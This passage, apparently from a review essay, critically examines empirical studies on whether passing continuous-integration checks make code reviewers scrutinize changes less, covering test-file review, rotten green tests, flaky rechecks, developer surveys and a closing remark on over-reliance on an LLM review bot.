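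Studies of comments could still use the same approach. Researchers would fit the regression to adopters and to similar non-adopters given an artificial adoption date, then subtract one result from the other. If comments fell by 10% among adopters and 8% among non-adopters, researchers could attribute only about 2 percentage points of the drop to CI. Neither the coverage bot study nor the GitHub Actions study includes projects that never adopted the tool, and their effects on comments are small enough that a modest change among such projects could cancel or reverse them.

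### Adoption dates and individual changes

Even a perfect estimate of how adoption changes discussion wouldn't show how reviewers respond to a passing check, because some pull requests still fail and the drop in discussion may come from those. One of the bot users said that when a pull request fails its tests and lowers coverage, maintainers "will not bother" with it and reject it. Rejecting pull requests this way reduces comments even if maintainers place no trust in passing checks. This may partly explain why the largest drop in the table of comments, about 17%, is on rejected pull requests. Over-trust is harmful when reviewers approve pull requests, and the same study found more comments on approved pull requests after a year.

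To study how reviewers respond to passing checks, researchers have to sort pull requests by build outcome, as Rahman and Roy (2018) did in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*.

Monthly medians can also hide a change in the reviews that matter most. Suppose the shop has ten pull requests in a month, with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 14 comments. The last two pull requests change how the shop handles payments. If reviewers begin to trust the checks and write only 3 and 4 comments on those two, the median is still 2.

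Comments also don't show which defects reviewers missed. A study by Vasilescu and Yu comes closer by examining code quality, and found that CI lets teams integrate more outside contributions without an observable loss of quality. This is some evidence that adopting CI doesn't lead to a surge in bad merges. But quality could hold steady even if reviewers caught a smaller share of defects, as in the review-time model, because the tests leave them fewer defects to miss.

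## Before-and-after evidence on how closely test code is reviewed

Comments on test files are a better sign of over-trust than comments in general, because after a project adopts CI, over-trust should make comments on tests rarer, while reallocation should make them more common.

### Why tests need a reader

A test can pass without checking anything. In *RTj*, Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019) call a passing test "rotten green" if it contains an assertion that never runs. An assertion is the line that compares the program's result with the expected one. In an example from Alibaba's Sentinel project, the test loops over a list and checks each item, but the list is always empty. The online shop would have the same problem if a test checked the amount of every partial refund in a test database that held none.

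With an automated tool, the researchers found 427 rotten tests in 26 of 67 popular Java projects, including 47 in the core of Flink, a data-processing system. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019), in *Rotten Green Tests*, had already found 294 among 19,905 tests in mature projects in the Pharo language, some of them at least five years old. That is only 1.5% of the tests, but Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021), in *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, found that rotten tests had hidden bugs in Pharo and Python code. These tools look for assertions that don't run, so they would miss one that runs but expects the wrong answer, such as the $50 that the refund author pasted into a test.

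In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah found 5,556 reports of test bugs that developers at the Apache Software Foundation had fixed, spread over 47% of its 448 sub-projects. Of the 443 they categorised by hand, 97% were false alarms, where the test fails although the code is correct. Fifteen were what they call silent horrors, where the test passes although the code is or could be wrong. Ten of the 15 involved a missing or faulty assertion. In two cases the corrected test failed, which revealed a bug in the product.

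The 3% share probably understates how common silent horrors are, because developers notice a failing test at once but have no reason to investigate one that passes. CI exposes most false alarms without a reviewer's help, so review matters most for the silent bugs. A careful reviewer can notice a missing assertion but may miss a loop over an empty list, which looks normal unless the reviewer knows the list is empty.

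### Test files on Gerrit

*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) is the standard baseline for how people review tests. The researchers collected 374,071 reviews of source code changes in three large projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. All three use Gerrit, where a change needs a review before it is merged into the main code.

The researchers first asked whether tests deserve as much review as production code, the code that users run. They built a model to predict which files would contain bugs and ranked nine attributes by how much each helped. The amount of recent change in a file was the most informative, scoring 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the file was a test was the least, at 0.085. They conclude that test files are no less likely than production files to have defects. This doesn't quite show that reviewers should spend equal effort on both,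 because if the Apache pattern holds in these projects, most defects in test files cause false alarms, which CI reveals anyway.

To compare discussion of test and production files, Spadini and colleagues kept only reviews with fewer than 50 files, a reviewer other than the author, and at least one comment. When a change included both kinds of file, 43% of production files received a comment, compared with 29% of test files. The odds ratio was 1.90, meaning the odds of receiving a comment were 1.90 times as high for production files as for test files.

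The gap disappeared when a change contained only one kind of file. Test files received comments 48% of the time and production files 44%. Reviewers seem to discuss tests less when production code also needs their attention. But test-only changes may be unusual in ways that invite discussion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of production code.

The team also interviewed 12 developers. Five said that reviewers sometimes don't look at the test files because it is enough that the tests exist. One of them said he trusts the developer who wrote the test, and added "maybe we trust too much sometimes". This resembles over-trust in a passing check, except that he trusts the test's author rather than its result. Another interviewee said his manager calls him about bugs in production, never about bugs in tests.

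The researchers had to exclude bots such as Jenkins, a CI server, from their count of reviewers, so at least some of the Gerrit reviews took place alongside automated builds. The figures therefore don't describe reviewing without CI, and the gap between production and test files may or may not be partly an effect of CI.

### Test files on GitHub

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on GitHub and added a before-and-after comparison. From the 495 most-forked repositories, they chose six projects with at least 375 days of activity both before and after adopting GitHub Actions: Pandas (data analysis), Moby (containers), Spark and Flink (data processing), VSCode (code editing) and TensorFlow (machine learning). They kept 68,892 of the six projects' 213,511 pull requests.

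The table compares how often files received at least one comment on the two platforms.

| Files in the change | Gerrit (Spadini and colleagues) | GitHub (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Production files, in changes with both kinds | 43% | 36% |
| Test files, in changes with both kinds | 29% | 27% |
| Odds ratio, changes with both kinds | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Production files, in changes with production files only | 44% | 39% |
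| Test files, in changes with test files only | 48% | 38% |
| Odds ratio, changes with one kind only | 0.86 | 1.05 |

The production-to-test ratio is closer to 1 on GitHub (1.54) than on Gerrit (1.90), which Sun and colleagues describe as more balanced reviewing. The ratio is lower on GitHub because reviewers there comment on fewer production files. Test files receive no more comments than on Gerrit.

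The platform may not be the reason either, because the two studies cover different projects. Within GitHub, the odds ratio for changes that include both test and production files ranges from about 0.94 in TensorFlow, where reviewers are slightly more likely to comment on tests than on production code, to about 2.9 in VSCode. The Gerrit figure is well within that range.

The researchers kept only pull requests that changed code and had a comment from somebody other than the author or a bot. This filter removed two-thirds of all pull requests and 88% of TensorFlow's. It is sensible for comparing production and test files, and the Gerrit study used a similar one. But it is a serious weakness for studying whether reviewers rely on passing checks, because it excludes reviewers who see that the checks passed and approve without commenting.

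Suppose reviewers at the shop receive 100 pull requests a month that change tests. Before adoption, they comment on 40 and discuss the tests in 20 of those. After adoption, they comment on 20 and discuss the tests in 10. They now discuss tests half as often, but the study would find no change because it includes only pull requests with comments, and the share of those with a comment on tests is 50% both before and after.

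### The jump at adoption

Sun and colleagues estimated the effect of adoption using a regression discontinuity design on the log odds ratio, with 12 months of data on each side. A positive jump means that reviewers' comments shifted toward production files.

Across all six projects, the estimated jump at adoption was 0.283, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.537). When the researchers removed VSCode and refitted the model, the jump was 0.329 and significant (p = 0.007), and the trend afterwards barely changed.

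Removing VSCode hardly changed the estimate but, judging by the p-values, cut its margin of error to about a quarter. VSCode's reviewers had left only 236 of their 24,796 comments on test files in the project's whole history, so a single comment can change its monthly ratio a lot. That is a decent reason to distrust the project's data. The researchers stress a weaker reason, which is that VSCode's reviewers favour production code far more than the other projects' reviewers do, so pooling it may break the design's assumptions. Their model already gives each project its own baseline, which absorbs a constant difference of that kind.

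They also decided to exclude the project after seeing the results. They report both versions and say that significance wasn't their only motive, but with six projects there were six ways to leave one out, and one of them could produce a significant result by chance. Refitting the model without each project in turn would show whether the result depends on the choice. Weighting each month by its number of comments would have dealt with the noise without removing any data.

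Even if the jump is real, it doesn't show that reviewers neglected tests. A rise of 0.329 in the log odds ratio multiplies the odds ratio by about 1.39. If reviewers had been commenting on 40% of production files and 30% of test files, they could now be commenting on the same share of production files but only about 24% of test files. They could equally be commenting on 48% of production files and still 30% of test files.

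The estimate is also based on only five adoptions of GitHub Actions, one per project. Although each project contributes 24 months of data, one or two that changed their review rules around the time they adopted it could have produced the jump. All five are among the most-forked projects on GitHub, with thousands of contributors, and a team of six at a company may respond quite differently to a passing check.

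### Pandas and Spark

Because the projects differed so much, Sun and colleagues also analysed each one separately. They measured the share of a pull request's changed test files that received a comment and the number of comments per changed test file, and took the monthly median of each.

Both measures fell in Pandas and Spark when the projects adopted GitHub Actions, and they kept falling in Spark afterwards. This is the study's most direct evidence that reviewers discuss tests less, since it doesn't depend on what happened to production files. To support the immediate drop, the researchers report p < 0.001 "for the intercept". In a model of this kind, the intercept is normally the starting level, not the change at adoption, so either the wording is imprecise or the p-value doesn't test the drop.

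In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the medians were at or near zero both before and after adoption. A median of zero means that at least half of the pull requests had no comments on their tests, and it can't fall any further, so these three projects provide little evidence about the effect of adoption. People rarely discussed tests in these projects, even in pull requests that attracted comments and even in Flink, where Martinez and colleagues found 47 rotten tests. The written results contain no mention of a fall for Moby, the sixth project.

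The researchers also plotted the share of pull requests that changed tests but received no comments on those tests. They report that this share rose after adoption in Pandas, Spark and TensorFlow. The share can show a change even when the median stays at zero, but they don't report a statistical test of the rise.

The case of Spark is weaker than it looks because its reviewers already had automated test results. Sun and colleagues date adoption to August 2019, when the first GitHub Actions configuration file appeared. But the project began running its tests in GitHub Actions only in July 2020, when its developers noted that the existing Jenkins build took more than seven hours (Apache Spark, 2020). For most of the year after the supposed adoption, then, the tests still ran on Jenkins. The arrival of automated testing is therefore unlikely to explain why Spark's reviewers commented less on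 tests.

Pandas adopted GitHub Actions in November 2019, so for both projects the effect of adoption is hard to separate from the effect of the move to working from home in 2020. The study also has no control group.

If adoption did cause the falls, they would count against the idea that reviewers shift their effort to tests, at least in these two projects. They would still fit either over-trust or authors fixing their tests before review.

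### Topics and first comments

The content of the comments could help distinguish these two explanations. Sun and colleagues randomly sampled 385 comments on test files from before adoption and 385 from after, and sorted them into six categories. Of these comments, 54.8% suggested improvements to tests that already worked, such as better names or less repetition, and 5.5% pointed out defects. Spadini and colleagues had earlier put 35% of comments on Gerrit in the improvement category and 9% in the defect category.

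The mix of topics did not change significantly after adoption (p = 0.184), but the researchers describe a decline in comments about defects, from about 28 before adoption to 14 after. If defects were the only category tested, a split this uneven would arise by chance roughly one time in 20, but with six categories, finding one like it is not surprising.

The decline might be harmless even if it is real, because the defect category includes warnings that a test may fail when it runs, and CI now reports those failures. Comments about assertions that check the wrong thing would be far more informative, because no automated run can replace them, but the sample's 42 defect comments are too few to divide further.

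The order of review also showed no significant jump after adoption (p = 0.862). In 6,166 pull requests that changed both test and production files, reviewers made their first comment on a test file 25.4% of the time before adoption and 26.0% after. This matches the earlier interviews on Gerrit, in which three developers preferred to start with the tests and seven with the production code. Reviewers were less likely to comment on tests first when the change to production code was large.

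But where a reviewer comments first may depend more on page layout than on their opinion of tests. Bacchelli (2022), a co-author of the Gerrit study, reported in a talk that reviewers started with the top file in more than half of reviews. According to The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post on data from 138 Java projects, the number of comments drops by about 16% with each successive file. GitHub lists files by path, and Java projects usually keep production code in a "main" folder and tests in a "test" folder, so production code comes first. A reviewer who reads the tests first but has no comments on them also counts as having started with production code. So adoption could change how people read tests without changing this measure much.

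### How the paper words its results

In the abstract, Sun and colleagues write that adoption "triggered a sharp pivot toward production code", despite differences between projects. This claim matches the results of the model that excludes VSCode. The model with all six projects showed no significant jump, and the abstract omits this result and the null results on topics and first comments.

They also write there that, after adoption, the review measures for tests "reached a median of zero". In half of the projects, the medians were already at or near zero before adoption, though readers will probably take the quote to mean that GitHub Actions made them fall to zero. The median number of comments per file was also zero on Gerrit, for both production and test files.

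The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change. Its conclusion describes "a brief, high-intensity surge in test code review" at adoption, followed by a shift toward production code, but in the regression the shift toward production code came at adoption. The researchers also call the effect temporary, though a jump followed by no change in trend means that the gap lasts for the whole year the model covers.

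Readers who see only the summaries will get the stronger version. *When testing meets code review*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the study's outcome as "mixed", a label taken from the introduction. It quotes the passage about declining discussion of test defects and improvements but omits the p-value of 0.184.

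## Comparisons of pull requests that passed and failed

Pull requests that pass their checks often differ from those that fail in ways that affect how much people comment on them. Most studies that group pull requests by build outcome only partly control for these differences.

### The claim that a pass brings more review

In 2017, Rahman and Roy examined 578,000 Travis CI builds of pull requests in open-source projects. They sorted the builds by outcome and by whether the pull request had received review comments around that build, as it had for 40% of them. Outcome and review comments were statistically associated (chi-squared test, p < 0.001). Rahman and Roy concluded that passed builds "encourage more code reviews than failed or errored builds", and suggested that reviewers feel more comfortable putting effort into code that has already met a quality threshold.

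If that were right, it would count against over-trust, since passing checks would attract reviewers. The first four columns of the table below come from their counts of builds. The last column gives the outcome of the earlier build, from a separate analysis of 8,870 pull requests whose comment counts changed from one build to the next.

| Build outcome | Builds | Share of all builds | Builds with review comments | Share of the 8,870 changed pull requests |
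|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 69% | 41.0% | 64% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 16% | 41.3% | 26% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 14% | 34.5% | 9% |
| Cancelled | 3,984 | 1% | 34.3% | 1% |

Passed builds had comments 41.0% of the time (164,174 of 400,747) and failed builds 41.3% of the time (39,025 of 94,571). Even if every build were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. The statistically significant result comes from the errored and cancelled builds, which had comments less often. An errored build breaks down before its tests could give a result, for instance because the service couldn't install a library.

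Rahman and Roy also counted the builds with each outcome and the builds with comments for each project and pull request, and report that passed builds were associated with the most review. This would happen even if reviewers ignored the build results, because passed builds are the most common. If people commented on 40% of builds whatever the outcome, a project with 1,000 builds would have about 690 passes, about 280 of them with comments, and only 65 failures with comments.

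### Builds, pull requests and the order of events

Taken at face value, the last column of the table contradicts the claim, suggesting that a failed build sets off more discussion than a passed one. Passed builds make up 69% of all builds but came before only 64% of the changes in comment counts, while failed builds make up 16% and came before 26%.

That comparison is only rough, because the first percentage is a share of builds, so a pull request with ten builds counts ten times, while the second is a share of pull requests. The second also includes only builds that were followed by another build. An author whose build fails usually pushes a fix, which starts a new build, but a pass is often the last build before the merge. If half of the passes were final builds and all the remaining builds were followed by another, passes would make up only 53% of the builds followed by another, which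 is less than 64%. So the figures don't show that failures draw more review either.

Rahman and Roy write that 28% of the 31,648 pull requests in this analysis received further reviews, but that figure counts every pull request whose number of comments changed, including those where it only fell. At most 6,307 pull requests, or 20%, gained comments, and 67% of those gains followed a passed build, which is close to the share of all builds that passed.

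The order of events is a bigger problem for the first comparison. According to Rahman and Roy, the data set generally counts the comments made between the previous build and the current one, so it pairs a build's result with comments that people wrote before that result existed.

Suppose the refund function's first build fails the formatting check. A colleague comments "please run the formatter", the author runs it, and the second build passes. A reviewer then leaves three comments about partial refunds, the author answers them without changing the code, and somebody merges the pull request. The data would show no comments for the failed build and one for the passed build, because the formatting comment counts towards the second build and the three later comments don't count towards either.

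Two other results in the paper are weaker than they appear. Projects in the top quarter for build frequency had 1.50 comments per build, compared with 0.84 in the bottom quarter, and Rahman and Roy interpret this as a sign of better review quality. But build frequency describes the whole project, and a busy project also has more people to comment. They also trained a model to predict which builds would be followed by new comments. They write in the abstract that it identifies 64% of these builds, but in their results 64% is the share of all builds that the model classified correctly, in a sample where guessing would get 50%. The model found only half of the builds that were followed by new comments.

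### Merging after a pass

In *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration*, Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019) collected 64,865 pull request discussions from 69 open-source projects, analysed the content of 857 of them, and surveyed 13 developers. Maintainers merged pull requests with a passed build more often than those with a failed one, and the surveyed developers confirmed this.

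According to *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), the chance of a merge was 1.5 times as high after a successful build. That could be a ratio of probabilities or of odds. If maintainers merged half of the pull requests that failed, they would have merged 75% of those that passed under the first reading and 60% under the second.

Zampetti and colleagues found that other factors in the review process influence the merge decision more than build outcome does. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021), an analysis of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects, found that the most important factor was whether the same person submitted and merged the pull request. The share of failed builds mattered in projects that used CI.

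A higher merge rate after a pass shows little about reviewers' scrutiny. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 changes are defective and the tests catch 60% of those, 80 of the 88 passing changes are sound and all 12 failing ones are defective. A reviewer who never made a mistake would merge 91% of the passing changes and none of the failing ones. A reviewer who read no code and relied only on the test result would have nearly the same merge rates, 100% and 0%.

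Maintainers merge some pull requests that failed their checks. Developers surveyed by Zampetti and colleagues said this can happen when somebody opens a new pull request to deal with the failure, or when the failure consists of minor static-analysis warnings. So at least some reviewers look into why a build failed before they decide what to do about it. This doesn't show whether they look as closely at why a build passed, and a pass gives them no error message to start from.

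Some of the talk about builds in the 857 discussions was about CI itself. In many pull requests, developers had to solve non-trivial problems with its configuration. For example, if the shop's CI service can't log in to the payment provider's test account, the refund pull request may get five comments about a password and none about the subtraction.

### How soon people close a passing pull request

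If reviewers look less closely after a pass, they might also finish sooner. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Latency Explained*, modelled how long pull requests stayed open, using the same number of pull requests and projects as the study of merge decisions. In projects that used CI, pull requests closed sooner if all their builds had passed. Whether all builds had passed accounted for 10.4% of the variation that the model explained, while the time until the first build finished accounted for 18.2%.

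In the same data, pull requests that went through CI took longer than those that didn't. When someone other than the author closed the pull request, the median time was 1,461 minutes with CI and 926 without. When authors closed their own, it was 310 minutes with CI and 51 without. Passing CI, however, was associated with faster handling, so a study that treated the use of CI as a passing result would get the direction of the association wrong.

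An earlier study, *Wait For It* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2015), didn't find the speed-up. It modelled how long 40,848 pull requests in 40 projects on Travis CI took to close. Having a test failure made almost no difference (a coefficient of −0.016 on a standardised scale, with a standard error of 0.009). The study included only pull requests that maintainers eventually merged, so it left out failures that led to rejection. The model also held constant the number of commits, the number of comments and the total time spent in CI. A failed test normally delays a pull request through these factors, since the author has to push another commit and wait for another build. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for comments and for the first build's duration, so the wider mix of pull requests in their data probably explains part of the disagreement.

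In their literature review, Soares and colleagues describe a 2016 study of 653,404 pull requests that found build status can lead teams to merge faster. They argue that studies of CI and merge times need to account for other influences, such as a project's age and its number of open pull requests.

Some fast pull requests may have had no reviewer. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the person who submitted a pull request also closed it in 40% to 45% of cases, depending on team size. When that person closed it and nobody had commented, the median time to close was 30 minutes. Without knowing who read the code, researchers can't tell whether such a pull request had a quick review or none.

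The time to the first comment is also hard to interpret. *Understanding the Time to First Response In GitHub Pull Requests* studied 111,094 closed pull requests from ten popular projects and found that bots frequently write the first response. A quick first response may therefore mean only that a bot posted a comment.

### Whether reviewers wait for the result

Yu and colleagues describe a process in which the core team reviews the code only if the tests pass. They found that the total time spent in CI was one of the strongest predictors of how long a pull request stayed open, and took this as evidence that integrators, the people who decide on merging, wait for the tests.

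Their measure of CI time may overstate its link to the time to close, because it runs from the opening of the pull request until CI has tested the last commit. If the author pushes a final commit three days after opening the pull request, both times will exceed three days, whether or not anyone was waiting for CI. Many first human responses probably came before the tests had finished, since the median time to the first response was 16 minutes and the median CI time was 39 minutes. Some of those responses may have been quick acknowledgements, not reviews.

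In this study, pull requests with an errored build closed much sooner than others. Yu and colleagues explain that the quick merge usually causes the error, because the CI service can't find the code once someone has merged the pull request and deleted the branch. This could also explain why errored builds had fewer comments in Rahman and Roy's data, since people would have merged many of those changes without much discussion.

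### Failures that disappear when CI runs again

A build can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, and a server can go down during a build. Maipradit, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, studied how often this happens in four projects of the OpenStack cloud platform, where a developer can comment "recheck" to make the bots run the same code again.

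The dataset contains 66,932 Gerrit reviews from 2012 to 2022. Each review has one or more patch sets, which are successive versions of the change. Bots reported a failure on 142,165 patch sets, and developers asked for a recheck on 36,783 of them (26%). Of the rechecked patch sets, 42% ended with a pass although nobody had changed the code. At least 15,482 failures, or 11% of all failing patch sets, therefore went away without a fix. The true number is probably higher because developers never rechecked most failures.

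These patch sets failed at first and later passed, so a study would count them as failures if it used the first result and as passes if it used the last. If reviewers treat the two outcomes differently, this mixing would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Developers rarely question a passing build the way they question a failing one. They rechecked 3% of the 80,428 patch sets whose builds had all succeeded, and over half of those rechecked included a non-voting test, whose failure doesn't affect the overall result. This difference is partly sensible, since only a failure blocks the merge. But a flaky test can also pass when it should have failed, and developers would rarely rerun it to find out.

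Rerunning a build until it passes can also make the pass weaker evidence that the change is sound. Suppose all the defective changes at the shop contain a timing bug that makes a test fail on 70% of runs. If 20 of 100 changes are defective and each gets one run, 6 defective changes pass, and the chance that a passing change is defective is 7%. If authors rerun each failed build up to twice, about 13 defective changes pass, and the chance doubles to 14%. By the earlier model, the reviewer should then spend about 14 minutes longer on a passing change than if each change had been run only once.

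Reviewers may notice the repeated runs. Maipradit and colleagues surveyed OpenStack developers and got 24 valid responses. One respondent, a core reviewer, wrote that after seeing many rechecks on a change, "I am less likely to review it right away". This is one person's remark, and it is about when they review a change, not how carefully.

The timing data fit that remark but don't establish it. The median review time was 2 hours 53 minutes for patch sets without a recheck and 40 hours 56 minutes for those that passed after a single recheck. The rerun itself took a median of only 1 hour 34 minutes, so most of the gap must come from something else. Reviewers may have put the change aside while it showed a failure, or the author may have taken a day to notice the failure. Some of the gap also comes from how review time is measured. It runs until the last activity on a patch set, so it is short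 for a patch set that the author quickly replaced. In reporting that rechecking increases waiting time by 2,200%, the researchers treat the whole difference as an effect of the recheck.

### What else differs between a pass and a failure

Small, simple pull requests are more likely to pass and also need fewer comments, so passing pull requests can get less discussion even if reviewers ignore the test results. Suppose a team receives 100 small pull requests and 100 large ones, and its reviewers write one comment on each small one and six on each large one without looking at the test results. If 90 of the small ones and 50 of the large ones pass, the passing pull requests average 2.8 comments and the failing ones 5.2. A researcher who compared these averages might wrongly conclude that passing checks make reviewers careless.

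People also comment on the failures themselves. If they write two extra comments of this kind on each failing change, the average for failures rises to 7.2, and the gap grows without any change in how closely anyone reads the code.

If reviewers don't open a pull request until it passes, nearly all of their comments will come after a pass, and passing will seem to attract review. Rahman and Roy's explanation, that reviewers are more comfortable with code that has passed, may describe this habit of waiting. But reviewers who wait for a pass could still read the code carelessly afterward.

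These effects can offset each other, so nearly equal comment rates, such as the 41.0% and 41.3% above, don't show that the result has no influence. The rates could be this close even if a pass greatly reduced scrutiny, because waiting could cancel out the difference.

The comparison also has the wrong baseline. To tell whether a pass lowers scrutiny, the right comparison is between a reviewer who sees a pass and the same reviewer without any result. A failure can also change how people review, by making them suspicious or persuading them to wait for a fix. Suppose reviewers spent 30 minutes on failing changes and 20 on passing ones. They might have spent 20 minutes on both without CI, in which case the failure added 10 minutes and the pass didn't change review time.

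### Comparing like with like

Comparing pull requests within the same project would remove differences between teams. Researchers could match passing and failing pull requests on size, author, and the part of the code they touch, and leave out comments about the build. In the example above, comparing changes of similar size would remove the false gap. Matching can't remove differences that nobody records, such as how hard a ten-line change is to understand.

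Rechecks let researchers compare reviews of the same code under different results. For the 15,482 OpenStack patch sets that went from failing to passing, they could compare reviewers' comments and approvals before and after the result changed. But the pass always comes second, so a reviewer who read the code while it showed a failure has less left to say once it passes. Patch sets from the same project and week that passed on the first run would be a better comparison group. If a server outage caused the failure, chance largely decided which patch sets it affected. This comparison would show how a temporary failure affects the review, but it would still not include reviewers who saw no result.

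To separate the effect of seeing a pass from the quality of the code, researchers could take only pull requests that eventually passed without any change to the code, and compare reviews begun while the checks were still running with those begun after the tick appeared. All of this code would be good enough to pass, but only the later reviewers would know that. Reviewers who start early may be keener or more careful than others, so it would help to use days when the CI servers had a long queue. On those days, more people would see the code without a result for reasons unrelated to the change or their own habits.

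Even comparing reviews that began before and after the checks passed would probably underestimate the effect, because a reviewer who sees that checks are running may expect them to pass and review less carefully, or may put off approving until they finish. The comparison would also need a better measure than the number of comments, such as the number of later bugs that researchers can trace to each set of reviews. If over-trust is common, more of those bugs should come from reviews that began after the checks passed.

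## What developers say a passing check does to their reviewing

Repositories don't record why a reviewer read one change closely and skimmed another, so some researchers have asked reviewers. Developers can explain what they think a pass means and why they review as they do, but they are less reliable about how much they check.

### Reasons in a survey of open-source developers

The largest set of answers comes from *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, for which Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues gathered 450 survey responses from contributors to 73 GitHub projects. Their repository data had shown that in 73% of projects, pull requests merged faster before Travis CI was adopted than after, so they asked how CI influences code review. In 335 of the 578 quotes they sorted from the answers (58%), respondents said that CI influences review. In 87 (15%) they said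 that it doesn't, and in the other 156 (27%) they took no clear position.

The researchers summarise this as "most participants", but they counted quotes, and a person who gave three reasons could count three times. Someone who wrote that CI makes no difference probably counted once. If 100 people gave two reasons each and another 100 said CI had no influence, two-thirds of the quotes would describe an influence although opinion was evenly split. The researchers also write that participants agree in 58% of the quotes that CI affects the time needed for review, but only 15 quotes mention faster review.

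An influence can also go in either direction. The table groups the 335 quotes by reason, and its last column adds an interpretation beyond the researchers' categories.

| Reason | Quotes | What it suggests about scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of work people did by hand | 139 | Less effort, perhaps rightly |
| Filtering out changes that break the build | 51 | Reviewers wait for a pass |
| Greater confidence | 43 | Less effort, rightly or not |
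| Earlier feedback | 38 | Authors fix faults before review |
| Better focus | 25 | Reallocation |
| Faster review | 15 | Less time, for whatever reason |
| Five rarer reasons | 24 | Mixed |

The paper's text gives 26 quotes for earlier feedback, but the total of 335 adds up only with 38.

In the automation category, one respondent said that CI had greatly reduced manual testing and let the whole team start reviewing. In the filtering category, another wrote that "we do not even start reviews before CI is green". This habit can make passing changes seem to attract review. Only 25 of the 335 quotes (7%) were about CI helping reviewers focus on harder matters, though people answering an open question won't list everything they think.

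All eleven reasons are benefits. A reviewer who relies too much on a passing check would probably experience that as confidence or speed, so their answer would be counted as one of those benefits.

### Confidence instead of checking the logic

One respondent in the confidence category said that review takes less time with CI because reviewers trust that the pull request works, and that they "focus more on code quality during the review than checking the logic". This shifts attention to code quality from correctness, which developers rank as their main reason for reviewing.

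At the online shop, such a reviewer could improve the refund function's names and structure and still miss the faulty subtraction. Reviewers are justified in scrutinizing some code less after good tests pass, but not the logic that those tests don't exercise.

Another respondent to the same survey described what sounds like the same shift, but with the opposite effect on attention to logic. That team uses linters to remove style complaints from review, and spends "more time thinking about the architecture and logic". The difference lies in the kind of check. A linter applies its formatting rules to every line and leaves almost no formatting for a person to judge, whereas a test tries only the inputs its author thought of. Reviewers who leave formatting to a linter therefore miss very little, but those who leave logic to the tests will miss whatever the tests miss.

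Respondents also disagreed about how much a pass should influence review. One gave the project's rule as "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge", where "looks sane" could mean half an hour's reading or a glance. Another thought CI has little to do with the speed of review, since it gives reviewers only "one bit of information" and they should look carefully at the code instead of the CI results. But this view describes what the project expects of its reviewers, and someone who sincerely holds it can still skip the test file when CI passes and they are tired or rushed.

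### Badly configured CI

If reviewers adjust their effort to the quality of the tests, they should describe checking more when the tests are poor. Silva and colleagues have some evidence on this from ten closed-source projects. They calculated 32 metrics of CI and review for 942 merge requests, though their project overview lists 2,812 and they don't explain the difference. In at least seven of the ten projects, merge requests whose CI took longer also took longer to merge, with correlations above 0.6. None of the comment counts they collected correlated that strongly with any CI metric, so these figures are weak evidence about scrutiny.

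The opinions come from one online session of about an hour with four reviewers, two of whom had only basic knowledge of CI. The researchers asked them to respond to the statement that review time grows in proportion to CI time, which was based on the correlation. Two moderately disagreed, one was neutral and one moderately agreed. Two of the four explained that the effect depends on whether the reviewer waits for CI before starting. Those who doubted the statement may have misjudged their own projects, or the correlation may come from something other than waiting, such as large changes taking longer both to test and to read.

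The session then turned to 14 bad CI practices that the team had catalogued earlier, and the reviewers commented on ten. Two reviewers commented on missing tests. One called a pipeline without tests incomplete, and the other said that a lack of regression tests (which check that old behaviour still works) undermines quality assurance. The researchers infer from this that reviewers must verify correctness by hand when tests are missing. If they are right, these reviewers sensibly respond to weak checks by checking more themselves, and they would check correctness less where tests exist.

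The conclusion that bad CI leads to undetected issues depends on a few remarks like this. Another remark was that a test environment similar to the real one helps keep problems out of production. These remarks are about checks that fail to catch bugs. None of the remarks the researchers quote is about a reviewer who missed a bug because the pipeline had passed.

A missing test suite is also the easiest weakness to notice. Reviewers at the shop would see that two tests ran for the refund function, but they would have to open the test file to learn that both cover only full refunds.

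### False confidence among Travis CI users

*Work practices and challenges in continuous integration* (Pinto, Castor and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 158 CI users. According to the abstract, some respondents said that CI increases confidence that the code is in a known state, and some reported "a false sense of confidence when blindly trusting tests". The abstract gives no number for either group, so it is unclear how common either view was. The second claim is also hard to dispute, because trusting tests blindly means having more confidence than is justified.

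The abstract doesn't mention reviewers. The connection to review comes from slides about the survey, *Work Practices, Challenges, Research Opportunities in Continuous Integration* (Pinto, 2018), which list a false sense of confidence as one of five challenges, along with setting up the environment, discipline, cost and flaky tests. One respondent wrote that relying too much on a passing build "can encourage a reviewer to merge code without a thorough review". The slides don't give a count either.

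This respondent raised reviewing unprompted, in answer to a general question about the challenges of using CI, which makes the answer more telling than agreement with a ready-made statement would be. But "can encourage" refers to a risk, and the respondent doesn't report having seen it happen. The sample may also be unusual. The invitation that Pinto shows went to a developer whose pull request had just broken a build, and people with that experience may think more about failures than about passes.

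In other answers on the slides, one respondent said that the confidence CI gives depends on test coverage, while another called CI "a warrant of quality of your code". Pinto lists the second remark among the benefits, although that belief could lead a reviewer to approve too quickly. Whether confidence is a benefit or a danger depends on how good the tests are, which a survey of opinions can't establish. The 43 quotes about confidence that Bernardo and colleagues collected can't establish it either.

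### The same worry about AI reviewers

Some teams now also use AI tools that post review comments on changes. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied the software division of Beko, a home appliance company, after it adopted a review bot built on a large language model. One of the 22 developers surveyed feared that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". A reviewer who assumes this will make omission errors, missing problems that the bot did not flag.

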